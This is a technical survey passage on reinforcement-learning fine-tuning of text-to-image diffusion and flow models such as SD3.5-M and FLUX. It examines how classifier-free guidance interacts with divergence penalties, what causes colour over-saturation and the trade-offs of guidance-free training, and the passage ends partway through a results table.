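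Fan and colleagues don't specify whether gradients pass through the null prediction either. They trained LoRA weights, small matrices added to a frozen network, in the network that makes both predictions. Updates for the conditional branch change these shared matrices, so stopping the gradient at the null prediction would not freeze the null branch. Freezing it requires switching off the LoRA weights for the null evaluation or taking that prediction from a copy of the base model.

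DPOK's supervised baseline is easier to classify because its penalty, as written, is unguided. The baseline adds noise to images that the base model generated beforehand and penalises the squared difference between the tuned and base models' predictions for the prompt. The reinforcement learning version instead applies its penalty to new images from the tuned model. On a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", the reinforcement learning penalty kept both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score high, while the supervised penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the images each method uses for its penalty.

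Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) adjusts step probabilities much as Flow-GRPO does, but its basic form has no reference model. The sampling code for a widely used version is in *modeling_sd_base.py* (Black and metric-space, 2023). It runs the prompt and the empty prompt through one network in a single batch, then combines the predictions at a default scale of 7.5. It calculates each step's log-probability from the combined prediction, so the recorded probabilities are those of the guided sampler. The sampling function records no gradients, so whether gradients reach the null branch depends on how the training step recomputes those probabilities.

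The file contains no KL term, so a developer who adds one has to choose whether to compute it from the guided or the unguided prediction. At w = 7.5 with a frozen null branch, the guided penalty is 56 times the unguided one. Whether the code sums or averages the penalty makes an even larger difference. Black and metric-space average the log-probability over all the numbers that represent an image, and a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384 of them. A penalty averaged the same way is 16,384 times smaller than the true divergence, so β values from code that sums aren't comparable with those from code that averages, even at the same guidance scale.

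Chen and colleagues tested subtracting the penalty from the reward before the policy update. The gradient then flows through the log-probabilities of the sampled steps, and the penalty only changes the size and sign of each update. If those log-probabilities are computed from guided predictions, gradients can reach the null branch even when the penalty compares only conditional predictions. In their speech experiments, DPOK and the version with the penalty in the reward both improved quality, while DDPO without a penalty did not. Those experiments support using a penalty but provide no evidence about whether it should be guided.

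The README for Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO code recommends a test for anyone adding a new model. When the model being trained is identical to the one that generated the rollouts, the ratio of each step's new probability to its recorded probability should be exactly 1. If the rollouts were guided, a training step that used only the conditional branch would generally fail this test, because it would compute a different mean. A correct policy update must therefore recompute the guided velocity at the rollout's scale. Gradients then reach both branches, unless the developer blocks them at the null prediction.

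The test doesn't cover the divergence penalty, and the README doesn't specify whether the code computes the penalty from the same step means. If it does, which is the simplest arrangement, the penalty is guided. The README advises starting with β = 0 on a new model to check that the reward rises, so early runs may have no penalty.

The README also includes configurations that train and test SD3.5-M without guidance. At w = 1, the guided and unguided penalties are identical, and neither the rollouts nor the updates use the null branch. The null branch's predictions can still change because the two branches share weights, but the loss does not measure this change.

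The May 2026 documentation for the Flow-GRPO implementation in verl-omni, an open-source training library, lists a switch and a coefficient for a KL loss against the reference model. It doesn't specify which prediction the loss compares or whether gradients pass through the null prediction. The default configuration copies the rollout's sampling settings to the model used in training, which suggests that both use the same guidance scale. The documentation's example of training all the weights of Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model, uses four GPUs but needs more if guidance is on. This is consistent with evaluating both branches during updates, although guided rollouts alone would also take more computation.

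### Models with guidance built in

Some generators have no separate null branch to penalise. One is FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight, guidance-distilled model from Black Forest Labs. In guidance distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's guided velocity in a single evaluation, so the sampler no longer combines two predictions. The student receives the guidance scale as an input, alongside the noisy image, the time and the prompt.

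DanceGRPO, a 2025 method that uses group-relative rewards like Flow-GRPO's, builds its code on FastVideo, a training library for image and video generators. A FLUX trainer from FastVideo (2025) passes a guidance value of 3.5 to the network and computes each step's log-probability from the single prediction it returns. The policy update therefore applies directly to the guided output, and there is no null branch to receive gradients. This call doesn't show whether a run includes a divergence penalty or how DanceGRPO treats a model with two branches.

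If a developer adds a penalty and gives the tuned and reference networks the same guidance scale as input, the penalty automatically compares their guided outputs. The shift in output is the shift in the velocity that the sampler follows, so the reward and the penalty act on the same quantity. This removes the w² discrepancy, and the linear calculation gives the intended shift.

An unguided reference is harder to obtain. Setting the scale input to 1 recovers the teacher's conditional branch only if the student learned that setting accurately, which it may not have if distillation covered only higher scales. Giving the two networks different scale inputs also recreates the earlier mismatch, in which the penalty is above zero before training and pushes the tuned model to undo its guidance.

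Distilled models can have hidden shifts too. In a model with two branches, the shifts at any two scales determine the shift at every other scale, but a distilled network takes the scale as an input and need not follow this rule. A penalty at 3.5 may therefore leave its output at 2 or 5 free to change. Adding a penalty at a second scale constrains the output there, but not necessarily at the scales in between.

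Some pipelines allow both kinds of guidance. verl-omni has one setting for the true guidance scale, which combines two predictions and is used for Qwen-Image, and another for the scale that a distilled model takes as input. If a developer turns on both, the sampler runs the distilled network with the prompt and with an empty prompt, then extrapolates from the two results. The branch algebra applies again, with the true guidance scale as w, but d_c and d_n now also depend on the distilled scale.

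## Over-saturation from guidance and from reward

Images from a guided, reward-tuned model sometimes have garish colours, harsh contrast and little fine detail. Strong guidance can cause this even in an untuned model, and long reward training can cause it even without guidance. A developer can correct the effect of guidance by changing the sampler, but this doesn't change the tuned weights.

### How strong guidance saturates an image

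At every step, the velocity implies a prediction of the finished image, m = x_t − t v. The formula is linear in the velocity, so guidance extrapolates this prediction too:

m_w = m_null + w (m_cond − m_null)

Suppose training pixels run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and at t = 0.5 the null branch predicts 0.2 for some pixel and the conditional branch predicts 0.5. At w = 4.5 the guided prediction is 0.2 + 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.55, which is brighter than any pixel in the training data.

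A deterministic step from t to t′ mixes this prediction with the current noisy image:

x_{t′} = (t′/t) x_t + (1 − t′/t) m_w

In a step from 0.5 to 0.4, m_w has a weight of 0.2. The guided prediction is 1.05 above the conditional one, so the pixel ends the step 0.21 higher than it would without guidance. The network makes its next prediction from this brighter input. If pixel values were Gaussian with variance 0.25 and guidance stopped here, an exact sampler would carry the whole 0.21 into the finished image. If guidance stays on, later steps can add to it. The inputs also become less like the noisy images the network was trained on, so its predictions become less reliable.

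The extrapolation can be especially large at the start, when Cai and colleagues found that a guided path heads well beyond the prompt's average image. In Peng and Ma's ring of clusters, which has a radius of 1, the first guided prediction at w = 3 lies at radius 3. The average of all images has very little contrast, so moving away from it tends to add contrast. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace over-saturation to low-frequency signals, the broad areas of colour and brightness. They argue that redundant information builds up in these signals over the steps. Their method detects this redundancy from the rate of change between steps and gives it less weight.

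### Correcting the guided prediction

Google's Imagen, a 2022 model that generated pixels directly, used a correction called dynamic thresholding. It sets s to a high percentile of the absolute pixel values in m_w and, if s is above 1, replaces the prediction with

m = clip(m_w, −s, s) / s

This brings the whole prediction back into range. Clipping at −1 and 1 without the division would leave large areas pure black or pure white. The method needs a fixed range of valid values, but most current models, including SD3.5-M, denoise a compressed representation called a latent, which has no such range.

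Lin and colleagues' guidance rescaling works for latents as well, because it takes its target contrast from the conditional prediction:

m = φ m_w · std(m_cond)/std(m_w) + (1 − φ) m_w

At φ = 1 the guided prediction has the same standard deviation as the conditional one, and at φ = 0 nothing changes.

Adaptive projected guidance, from Sadat and colleagues, changes the direction of the extrapolation. It splits the difference Δ = m_cond − m_null into a part parallel to m_cond and a part perpendicular to it, then shrinks the parallel part by a factor η between 0 and 1:

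m = m_cond + (w − 1)(Δ_perp + η Δ_par)

Adding a vector parallel to m_cond only rescales m_cond, which raises contrast without changing the content. The full method also limits the length of Δ and subtracts part of the updates from earlier steps.

Peng and Ma's posterior-mean capping keeps the direction of guidance but reduces its strength when the prediction would grow too large. It uses m_cond + bΔ, where b is the largest value up to w − 1 that satisfies

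‖m_cond + bΔ‖ ≤ Γ ‖m_cond‖

The developer chooses Γ, the largest allowed growth. The limit on b has a closed form:

b_max = [−m_cond·Δ + √((m_cond·Δ)² + (Γ² − 1)‖Δ‖²‖m_cond‖²)] / ‖Δ‖²

The calculation needs no extra network evaluations and doesn't change guidance that is already within the limit. In Peng and Ma's experiments, which included SD3.5, capping improved the trade-off between prompt agreement and variety, especially at high w.

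The table applies these corrections to an image of four pixels, the first of which is the pixel from the example above.

| Prediction at w = 4.5 | Pixel values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Null branch | 0.20, 0.40, −0.40, −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Conditional branch | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain guidance | 1.55, 0.85, −0.85, −1.55 | 1.25 |
| Dynamic thresholding, s = 1.55 | 1.00, 0.55, −0.55, −1.00 | 0.81 |
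| Guidance rescaling, φ = 1 | 0.62, 0.34, −0.34, −0.62 | 0.50 |
| Projected guidance, η = 0 | 0.85, 0.15, −0.15, −0.85 | 0.61 |
| Posterior-mean capping, Γ = 1.2 | 0.65, 0.55, −0.55, −0.65 | 0.60 |

Thresholding and rescaling keep the guided image's pattern but lower its contrast. Projection exaggerates the pixel differences that the prompt introduced. Capping stays closest to the conditional prediction because here it cuts the effective guidance scale from 4.5 to about 1.5.

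Another remedy is to use w only between two noise levels and w = 1 elsewhere. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested where guidance helps by setting w = 2 in one narrow window of noise levels at a time, using a small ImageNet model. Guidance worsened FID when the noise was more than about five times as strong as the signal and improved it by 4–10% when the noise was less than about three times as strong. In rectified-flow time those limits are t = 0.83 and t = 0.75, though they could be quite different for a large text-to-image model. The result fits the account of early overshoot, since extrapolation from the average image does the most damage at high-noise steps.

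### Why some extra contrast helps

People prefer guided images, which is odd if guidance pushes predictions out of range. Backour and colleagues first checked whether guidance makes the prediction of the clean image more accurate. On SD3.5-M, the published guidance scale of 4.5 raised the prediction error at every step, by up to a factor of four. For most models they tested, the error was lowest at a scale of 1 or below.

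Their explanation starts from the fact that the network predicts an average, and averages vary less than the images they come from:

Var(E[x_0|x_t]) = Var(x_0) − E[Var(x_0|x_t)]

Guidance puts the missing variance back. The right scale is then the one at which guided predictions, over a sample of noised training images, vary as much as the clean images do:

Var(m_cond) + 2(w − 1) Cov(m_cond, Δ) + (w − 1)² Var(Δ) = Var(x_0)

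This rule gives w = 7.44 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 (the published value is 7.5) and w = 4.14 for SD3.5-M. Across eleven models for images, video, audio and other data, its scales had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published ones. Variance here refers to single-step predictions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that guidance makes finished images for the same prompt less varied.

On this account, over-saturation begins where guidance adds more variance than was missing. The threshold is imprecise, because the best guidance scale depends on how it is measured. For SD3.5-M, it is 1.6 by FID and 2.4 by a similar metric that uses different image features, but raters in an informal study preferred images generated at 4.14 to those at either scale.

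The rule also suggests that reward tuning can change how much guidance a model needs. If tuning makes the conditional branch's predictions more vivid, less variance is missing, so the matching scale falls. As a rough illustration, if the four pixels above should have a standard deviation of 0.75, the matching scale is 2.2. It falls to 1.6 if tuning strengthens both branches' predictions by 20%. A scale that suited the base model could therefore over-saturate the tuned model's images, even if guidance works exactly as before.

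### Saturation in training without guidance

The clearest case of saturation from reward training alone is in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, by McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026). Their method generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences along the way, and scores both. It then shifts the velocity at every step towards the higher-scoring image. They trained SD3.5-M for up to 1,000 epochs with no guidance and no divergence penalty. The reward was PickScore plus a tenth of an alignment score from 0 to 100, which was based on a vision-language model's (VLM's) judgement of whether the image matched its caption.

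Image quality peaked at around 200 epochs. After that, variety fell and colours became steadily more saturated. PickScore rose at first, then dropped once the colours were extreme. HPSv2, which was not part of the reward, followed a similar pattern.

Because PickScore fell, training probably wasn't just exploiting a bias toward saturated colour in that score. McAllister and colleagues also trained on PickScore alone, and after 200 epochs the images looked somewhat muted. One possible cause is the VLM term, the other half of the reward. It can contribute up to 10 points, whereas PickScore rose by only about 3 points when optimised alone, so training could give up some PickScore for better alignment. Colour may also have drifted, since neither term measures it directly and McAllister and colleagues warn that training lets qualities the reward doesn't specify change freely. Their results don't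 separate these explanations.

Long training also does not always cause saturation. Flow-GRPO, trained on the same reward without guidance or a penalty, improved for about 500 epochs and then developed other faults. Grid-like patterns and stripes appeared and disappeared, sometimes within five epochs, and at some stages most prompts produced simple cartoons.

A divergence penalty should resist a colour shift, because changing the colours of a whole image changes the velocity. The published comparisons support this only indirectly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) list extreme saturation among the known ways to exploit a reward model, and they trained SD3.5-M on GenEval with and without a penalty. On HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, the base model scored 9.70, the run with a penalty (β = 0.01) scored 10.17, and the run without one scored 6.91. The penalty also preserved variety, but after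 the same number of steps the GenEval score was only 0.81 with the penalty, compared with 0.94 without it. The faults they describe in images from unpenalised training are noise and blurred backgrounds, and none of their metrics isolates colour.

### Saturation from guided samples, with no reward

Guidance can also cause over-saturation through the training data. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on its own guided images, weighting every image equally so that no reward was involved. At w = 4 the images became highly saturated and filled with sharp geometric patterns, while at w = 2 they became blurry. Both runs collapsed into abstract patterns after a few hundred epochs.

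This could compound over successive rounds. If the conditional branch learned to reproduce the guided velocity exactly and the null branch stayed fixed, each round would multiply the gap between them by w, so two rounds at w = 4 would have the effect of w = 16. But this calculation also predicts the same growth, only slower, at w = 2, and that run became blurry instead. The model doesn't learn the guided velocity exactly from guided images, so the calculation explains why errors can grow but not what they will look like.

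Flow-GRPO doesn't have this loop, because a group of images with equal scores produces no policy update. Guided rollouts can still make the model's images more saturated, but only if the more saturated images in a group tend to score higher.

### What reward models favour

Whether reward-tuned models over-saturate images depends on the reward model. The best measurements come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. The researchers generated 16 candidates for each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour. For an inpainting model called BrushNet, colour scored 81.3 after training with HPSv2 and 70.6 after training with PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, the scores were much closer, at 71.0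 and 69.8. Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images unnaturally vivid, but it improved the plainer images from FLUX.1 Fill.

The study traces the difference to the human choices used to train the reward models. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's training set, GPT-4 rated the colours of the preferred images 4.1 points higher than those of the rejected ones. In PickScore's training set, the gap was −0.2. The HPSv2 result supports a bias towards vivid colour, while PickScore's near-zero gap suggests indifference to colour more than a preference for muted images.

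Training on HPSv2-type rewards has produced saturated images elsewhere. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens rather than by denoising. Its images developed vibrant backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. Adding an object detector as a second reward made training more stable but didn't remove the saturation.

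In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute a different bias to each reward model: reddish tones to HPSv2, purple to PickScore, overexposure to ImageReward and over-saturation to HPSv2.1. They report no colour measurements to support these observations. Their remedy is to score each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and to use the difference as the reward. This cancels any preference that is the same under both prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, human judges rated 38.9% of the images from this method excellent for realism, compared with 8.2% for the base model and 5.9% for the same training method with an ordinary reward. This is good evidence that a large part of HPSv2.1's signal has little to do with realism, although the judges did not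 rate saturation separately.

Newer reward models have related faults. In one example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 scored a colour image above a black-and-white one for a prompt that specified black and white. *Position* (2025), a paper on how reward models narrow artistic style, found that HPSv3 strongly favours clean, polished images over deliberately unattractive photographs, even when the prompt specifies the latter.

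In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes, randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images to try to make the model less sensitive to such features. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising while real quality levelled off and then declined. The same happened when they used PickScore as the reward. Varying the colours may reduce colour bias, but it did not make the reward safe to optimise by itself.

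### Does guidance amplify the reward's effect?

Reward tuning can make predictions more vivid, and guidance extrapolates predictions, so it seems natural that guidance would amplify saturation from the reward. The algebra of the two branches shows that this depends on how the null branch moves. Suppose tuning raises the conditional prediction for the example pixel from 0.50 to 0.60:

| Effect of tuning | Conditional | Null | Guided, w = 4.5 | Rise in guided prediction |
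|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.55 | |
| Only the conditional branch changes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Both predictions grow by 20% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.86 | 0.31 |
| Both predictions rise by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

When both branches gain contrast in proportion, the guided prediction rises 3.1 times as much as the conditional one, more than with equal shifts but less than with a frozen null branch. The null branch probably moves in a similar direction to the conditional one, because a general increase in saturation affects all prompts and the two branches share their weights. Amplification by less than w is therefore plausible, but it doesn't follow from the algebra alone that there is any amplification.

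The experiments don't settle the matter. McAllister and colleagues' long unguided run shows that reward training can saturate images without guidance, and the self-training experiment shows that guidance can saturate them without a reward. When McAllister and colleagues trained with guidance on, the images had a high-contrast look, but reward training changed them only slightly, mainly by adding background detail. This is weak evidence against strong amplification when training and evaluation use the same guidance scale. In that case, the reward scores the guided image, so a reward that falls at extreme saturation, as PickScore did, can limit it.

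A direct test would measure colour saturation in images from the base model and the tuned model, each at w = 1 and at a higher scale. If the saturation gap between the two models is wider at the higher scale, guidance amplifies the reward's effect. Tracking the null branch's predictions would also show which row of the table is most accurate.

### Anti-saturation samplers on a tuned model

Most corrections for guidance use the conditional prediction as their reference, so they preserve any extra contrast that reward training has added to it. If both branches' predictions grow by 20%, the outputs of guidance rescaling, the projection step and posterior-mean capping also grow by 20%. Limiting guidance to an interval doesn't help either, because the sampler follows the saturated conditional branch outside that interval. Dynamic thresholding uses a fixed range instead. As long as s is above 1,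 it divides out the extra contrast, and that step's output is the same as before tuning.

These samplers can still reduce the divergence between the tuned and base models' outputs. The per-step penalty is proportional to the squared difference between their predictions at a given noisy image. For the four-pixel image with both branches 20% stronger, the squared differences are as follows when both models use the same sampler:

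| Sampler used by both models | Squared difference, tuned from base |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.040 |
| Plain guidance | 0.250 |
| Guidance rescaling, φ = 1 | 0.040 |
| Projected guidance, η = 0 | 0.060 |
| Posterior-mean capping, Γ = 1.2 | 0.058 |
| Dynamic thresholding | 0 |

Rescaling removes the amplification from guidance but leaves the shift that tuning made in the conditional branch. Anyone who uses that sampler gets the reduction, but it disappears if they return to plain guidance. With thresholding, the step's divergence is zero even though both branches have changed.

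If only the tuned model uses the corrected sampler, the effect on its difference from the base model depends on whether the base is guided. Rescaling the tuned model's prediction reduces the squared difference between it and the unguided base from 4.24 to 0.14, but increases the squared difference between it and the base with plain guidance from 0.25 to 1.69.

Using a corrected sampler during training could also hide an increase in contrast. With dynamic thresholding, a proportional increase at steps where s is above 1 would change neither the reward nor a penalty on the thresholded prediction. The increase could build up in the weights and appear only when someone samples the model without thresholding. A penalty on the conditional branch's own prediction would still change with contrast, so it would reveal the problem during training.

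## Training without guidance

In guidance-free training, the model generates its rollouts with the conditional branch alone, the update uses only that branch's loss, and the tuned model runs at w = 1 afterwards. Any divergence penalty compares the tuned and frozen models' conditional predictions. Before tuning, unguided SD3.5-M gets only about a quarter of GenEval's prompts right, so reward training has to make up for the missing guidance before it can improve on the guided model.

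### Why developers leave guidance out

Liu and colleagues added unguided training to their Flow-GRPO code in October 2025. The README now recommends leaving guidance out of both training and testing for speed, since rollouts and updates then need one branch instead of two. The same recipe also trains on only some of the denoising steps and changes the noisy sampler, and the README doesn't report how much time dropping guidance saves by itself. Its justification for dropping guidance is that "the RL process effectively performs CFG distillation", meaning that the conditional branch learns to do what guidance did.

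In DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues object to guidance because it means reward training must optimise two models, one conditional and one unconditional, which they call complicated and inefficient. They also interpret guidance as offline reinforcement, with the conditional branch as the good example and the unconditional branch as the bad one. If reward training can supply better examples of both, guidance becomes unnecessary.

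McAllister and colleagues turned off both guidance and the divergence penalty to compare reinforcement learning algorithms, because either can mask differences between the algorithms. They add that ideally neither would be needed. Turning both off is a sensible experimental control, but it isn't evidence that a deployed model should do without guidance or a penalty.

### DiffusionNFT's loss

DiffusionNFT's loss shows how reward training can resemble guidance. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of images, and the algorithm converts each raw reward R into a number r between 0 and 1:

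r = ½ + ½ clip((R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale of r. An average image gets 0.5, and one that beats the group mean by Z/2 gets 0.75. Zheng and colleagues treat r as the probability that the image is a positive example, so each image counts partly as positive and partly as negative.

The algorithm then adds noise to the finished images, as in pretraining, which gives a noisy image x_t and a target velocity u = x_1 − x_0. Let v_old be the prediction of the model that generated the rollouts and v_θ the prediction under training. The loss uses two combinations of them:

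v⁺ = (1 − b) v_old + b v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b) v_old − b v_θ

L = E[ r ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − u‖² ]

Zheng and colleagues call v⁺ and v⁻ the implicit positive and negative policies, implicit because only one network is trained. The two policies lie at equal distances on opposite sides of v_old. Training pulls v⁺ towards the velocity of a high-reward image, which moves v_θ the same way, and pulls v⁻ towards the velocity of a low-reward image, which moves v_θ the opposite way. The constant b, which the paper writes as β, sets the size of the move and is unrelated to the coefficient of a divergence penalty.

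With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is

v_θ = v_old + (2/b)(1 − h)(v_old − v_low)

Here v_low is the average velocity of the low-reward rollouts after noise is added back, and h is the average r of the rollouts that could have led to x_t. Guidance has the same form:

v_w = v_cond + (w − 1)(v_cond − v_null)

The low-reward average replaces the null branch, and 2(1 − h)/b replaces w − 1. When h = 0.5, b = 1 corresponds to w = 2 and b = 0.1 to w = 11. Zheng and colleagues use both values of b, choosing 0.1 when they want the reward to rise faster. They take only a few training steps towards this target before generating new rollouts.

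Guidance uses the null branch, learned in pretraining, as its bad example, and contrasts it with the conditional branch on the whole prompt. DiffusionNFT takes its bad examples from the current model and contrasts them with good ones only on what the reward measures. If the reward measures only text, the training signal doesn't cover guidance's other effects.

The negative term is essential in this method, because rewards collapsed almost at once without it. The rollout model also has to change gradually. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with the newly trained model after every round, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed, so they used a running average of the weights instead.

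The formula for the best prediction assumes that v_old equals the rollout velocity. A well-trained model sampled at w = 1 roughly meets this condition, but a guided one generally doesn't. In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu and colleagues found that this mismatch can make the standard loss collapse on guided rollouts. The mismatch is therefore a mathematical reason to train DiffusionNFT without guidance, in addition to the two reasons that Zheng and colleagues give.

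### Does reward training distil guidance?

The scores partly support the distillation remark. McAllister and colleagues repeated their training run at w = 1, 2 and 4.5, using their combined reward of PickScore and prompt alignment. The three models started far apart on separate tests of alignment and human preference, but the gap narrowed during training. Guidance still raised both measures somewhat and reduced variety. At equal variety, the unguided tuned model's images had noticeably more detail than the guided base model's. McAllister and colleagues consider it debatable whether guidance is still worth using after tuning.

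But models can reach similar scores with different predictions. If reward training distilled guidance exactly, it would change the conditional prediction by (w − 1)(v_cond − v_null), and the angle between the learned change and the guidance direction would be zero. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average angle of about 93.5° after training on GenEval. The cosine of that angle is −0.06, so the learned change is nearly orthogonal to the guidance direction, with a small component in the opposite direction.

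They then rotated the learned change during sampling without changing its length. Rotating it towards the guidance direction made images clearer and improved their agreement with the prompt, but lowered the GenEval reward. Rotating it well past 90° quickly ruined the images. The 93.5° angle is better evidence that the learned change was unrelated to guidance than that it opposed guidance, because unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. At least for this reward, training raised the score in a different way from guidance, and the model did not learn some of the benefits guidance provides.

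### The regularisation argument

The divergence penalty gives a separate reason to train at w = 1. Only the conditional branch is used, so the penalty measures the same model that generates the images. The sampled velocity shifts by d_c, whatever happens to the null branch. The factor of w² between the intended and actual shift disappears, and shifts in the two branches can't cancel at the training scale and reappear at another.

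An ordinary conditional penalty also keeps its guarantee for the generator that people will use. The guarantee, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes, is that the divergence between sampling paths is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images.

Distillation experiments show that the two-branch problem occurs in practice. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) examines students that keep both branches and learn to match a teacher's guided velocity. Errors in the two branches can cancel at the guidance scale used in training, and in the paper's experiments plain guided matching got sharply worse when the evaluation scale moved away from the training scale.

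Regularisation is not the stated reason for training without guidance in any of the three pipelines. The reason in the Flow-GRPO README is speed, Zheng and colleagues object to using two models on grounds of complexity and efficiency, and McAllister and colleagues switched the penalty off in their main experiments. The regularisation argument follows from the algebra of the two branches, so it holds regardless of their reasons.

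Whether the penalty equals the divergence depends on how the code computes it. McAllister and colleagues use a plain squared distance between the tuned and base velocities, without the weight k_t, and they report that Flow-GRPO's implementation does the same. This penalty measures the right model but weights the steps differently, so its value isn't the divergence.

The argument also says nothing about whether the reference is worth staying close to.

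### What an unguided reference costs

In the earlier pixel example, an unguided model would have to raise its conditional prediction from 3 to 6.5 to match the guided base at w = 4.5, which would add 12.25 k_t to the penalty. The guided base already made that prediction, so this part of the divergence comes only from relearning guidance.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the guided density has a divergence of 0.40 nats from the unguided one, nearly as much as the 0.50 nats from reward tuning. A reported divergence of 0.50 nats from an unguided reference could therefore come from a large change that is new to guidance users, or mostly from recovering the outputs they already got with guidance.

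The reward objective leads to the same conclusion, because an unguided reference lacks the prompt-matching reward that a guided one implicitly adds. The unguided reference is the conditional branch, so the prompt still has some influence, but any improvement in prompt matching has to come from the explicit reward.

McAllister and colleagues trained SD3.5-M without guidance, using a penalty with weight β = 0.04, Flow-GRPO's default. The penalty clearly preserved variety but reduced prompt alignment and human preference to some extent. The result depended strongly on β. The trade-off looked similar for Flow-GRPO and for their own finite-difference method, although their method would need a lower β to reach its best balance.

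This would be expected if the penalty made it harder for the model to relearn guidance, since the unguided reference is more varied and follows prompts less well. But a penalty would probably slow progress on the reward with any reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost alignment is due to the missing guidance. A run with the same β and a guided reference would help separate the two effects.

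*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reference. It trains and samples only the conditional branch, but penalises that branch's distance from the frozen model's guided prediction. In the pixel example, the penalty starts at 12.25 k_t and falls as the conditional prediction approaches 6.5, so it pushes the model to learn guidance. Without the reward, the method is ordinary guidance distillation. With the reward, the tuned model stays close to the generator that people were using before.

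### Losses outside the reward

The main objection to unguided training is that a narrow reward can destroy abilities it doesn't measure. In the GuidanceNFT paper, Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with standard DiffusionNFT at w = 1 on three rewards, then tested each resulting model without guidance. The third reward combined PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

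| SD3.5-M | GenEval | OCR accuracy | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no guidance | 0.283 | 0.113 | 20.69 | 0.199 | −0.594 |
| Base, w = 4 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 22.38 | 0.276 | 0.820 |
| Tuned on OCR | 0.035 | 0.971 | 19.61 | 0.137 | −1.679 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 0.855 | 0.434 | 21.70 | 0.234 | 0.271 |
| Tuned on three learned scores | 0.671 | 0.497 | 23.51 | 0.332 | 1.397 |

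The model tuned on OCR renders text almost perfectly but does worse than even the unguided base model on every other score. It often writes the requested words but leaves out the scene around them. The model tuned on GenEval has other scores between those of the unguided and guided base models. Each row for a tuned model comes from a single training run after 200 updates. Repeating the evaluation with another seed changed the scores very little, but another training run might differ more.

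*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) reports similar damage. Unguided DiffusionNFT reached an OCR accuracy of 0.97, but its aesthetic score fell to 3.52. DGPO, another method that learns from finished images, had a DeQA score of only 2.13. The paper attributes the damage to the models fitting artefacts in coarse rollouts. Its own method reached the same OCR accuracy without guidance and with much better image quality, so the choice of algorithm explains part of the loss of quality.

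The reward explains another part. When Liu and colleagues used their guided method on the OCR reward, the GenEval score was 0.488, far above 0.035 but still below the guided base's 0.636. Guidance thus reduced the harm from a narrow reward but did not eliminate it.

### Would a broader reward help?

One reply is that nobody should tune a general image generator on text accuracy alone. The last row of the table supports this. With three learned scores as the reward, the unguided model beat the guided base on GenEval and ImageReward, neither of which it was trained on, and nearly matched it on OCR accuracy.

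Zheng and colleagues combined five rewards, training first on prompts for human preference and then on GenEval and OCR. Their unguided model scored 1.49 on ImageReward and 6.01 on an aesthetic score, compared with 0.85 and 5.36 for the guided base. Neither score was part of the reward, but ImageReward predicts human preference, as the PickScore and HPSv2.1 rewards do, so it is a weaker test than a score that measures something unrelated.

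A broader reward works to the extent that it measures what guidance provided, so it can still leave gaps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tuned Z-Image, another text-to-image model, with a DiffusionNFT-style method and several rewards. Prompt alignment rose almost to the guided base model's level, at 85.8 on the DPG benchmark compared with 86.0. But on MANIQA, a measure of image quality, the tuned model scored 0.41 and the guided base model 0.53. McAllister and colleagues also found that every reward they tried, including their combined one, reduced variety.

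### Would a stronger penalty help?

The other reply is that the OCR run was barely restrained, with a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001. Liu and colleagues didn't test a stronger penalty in that setting. The closest evidence comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues, who compared a default and a larger penalty on Z-Image under four rewards. Before tuning, guidance raised the model's scores from 78.5 to 86.0 on DPG, from 3.02 to 3.92 on DeQA and from 0.35 to 0.53 on MANIQA.

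| Reward | DPG, default penalty | DPG, larger penalty | DeQA, default penalty | DeQA, larger penalty | MANIQA, default penalty | MANIQA, larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 79.8 | 83.3 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| PickScore | 82.8 | 82.2 | 3.71 | 3.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
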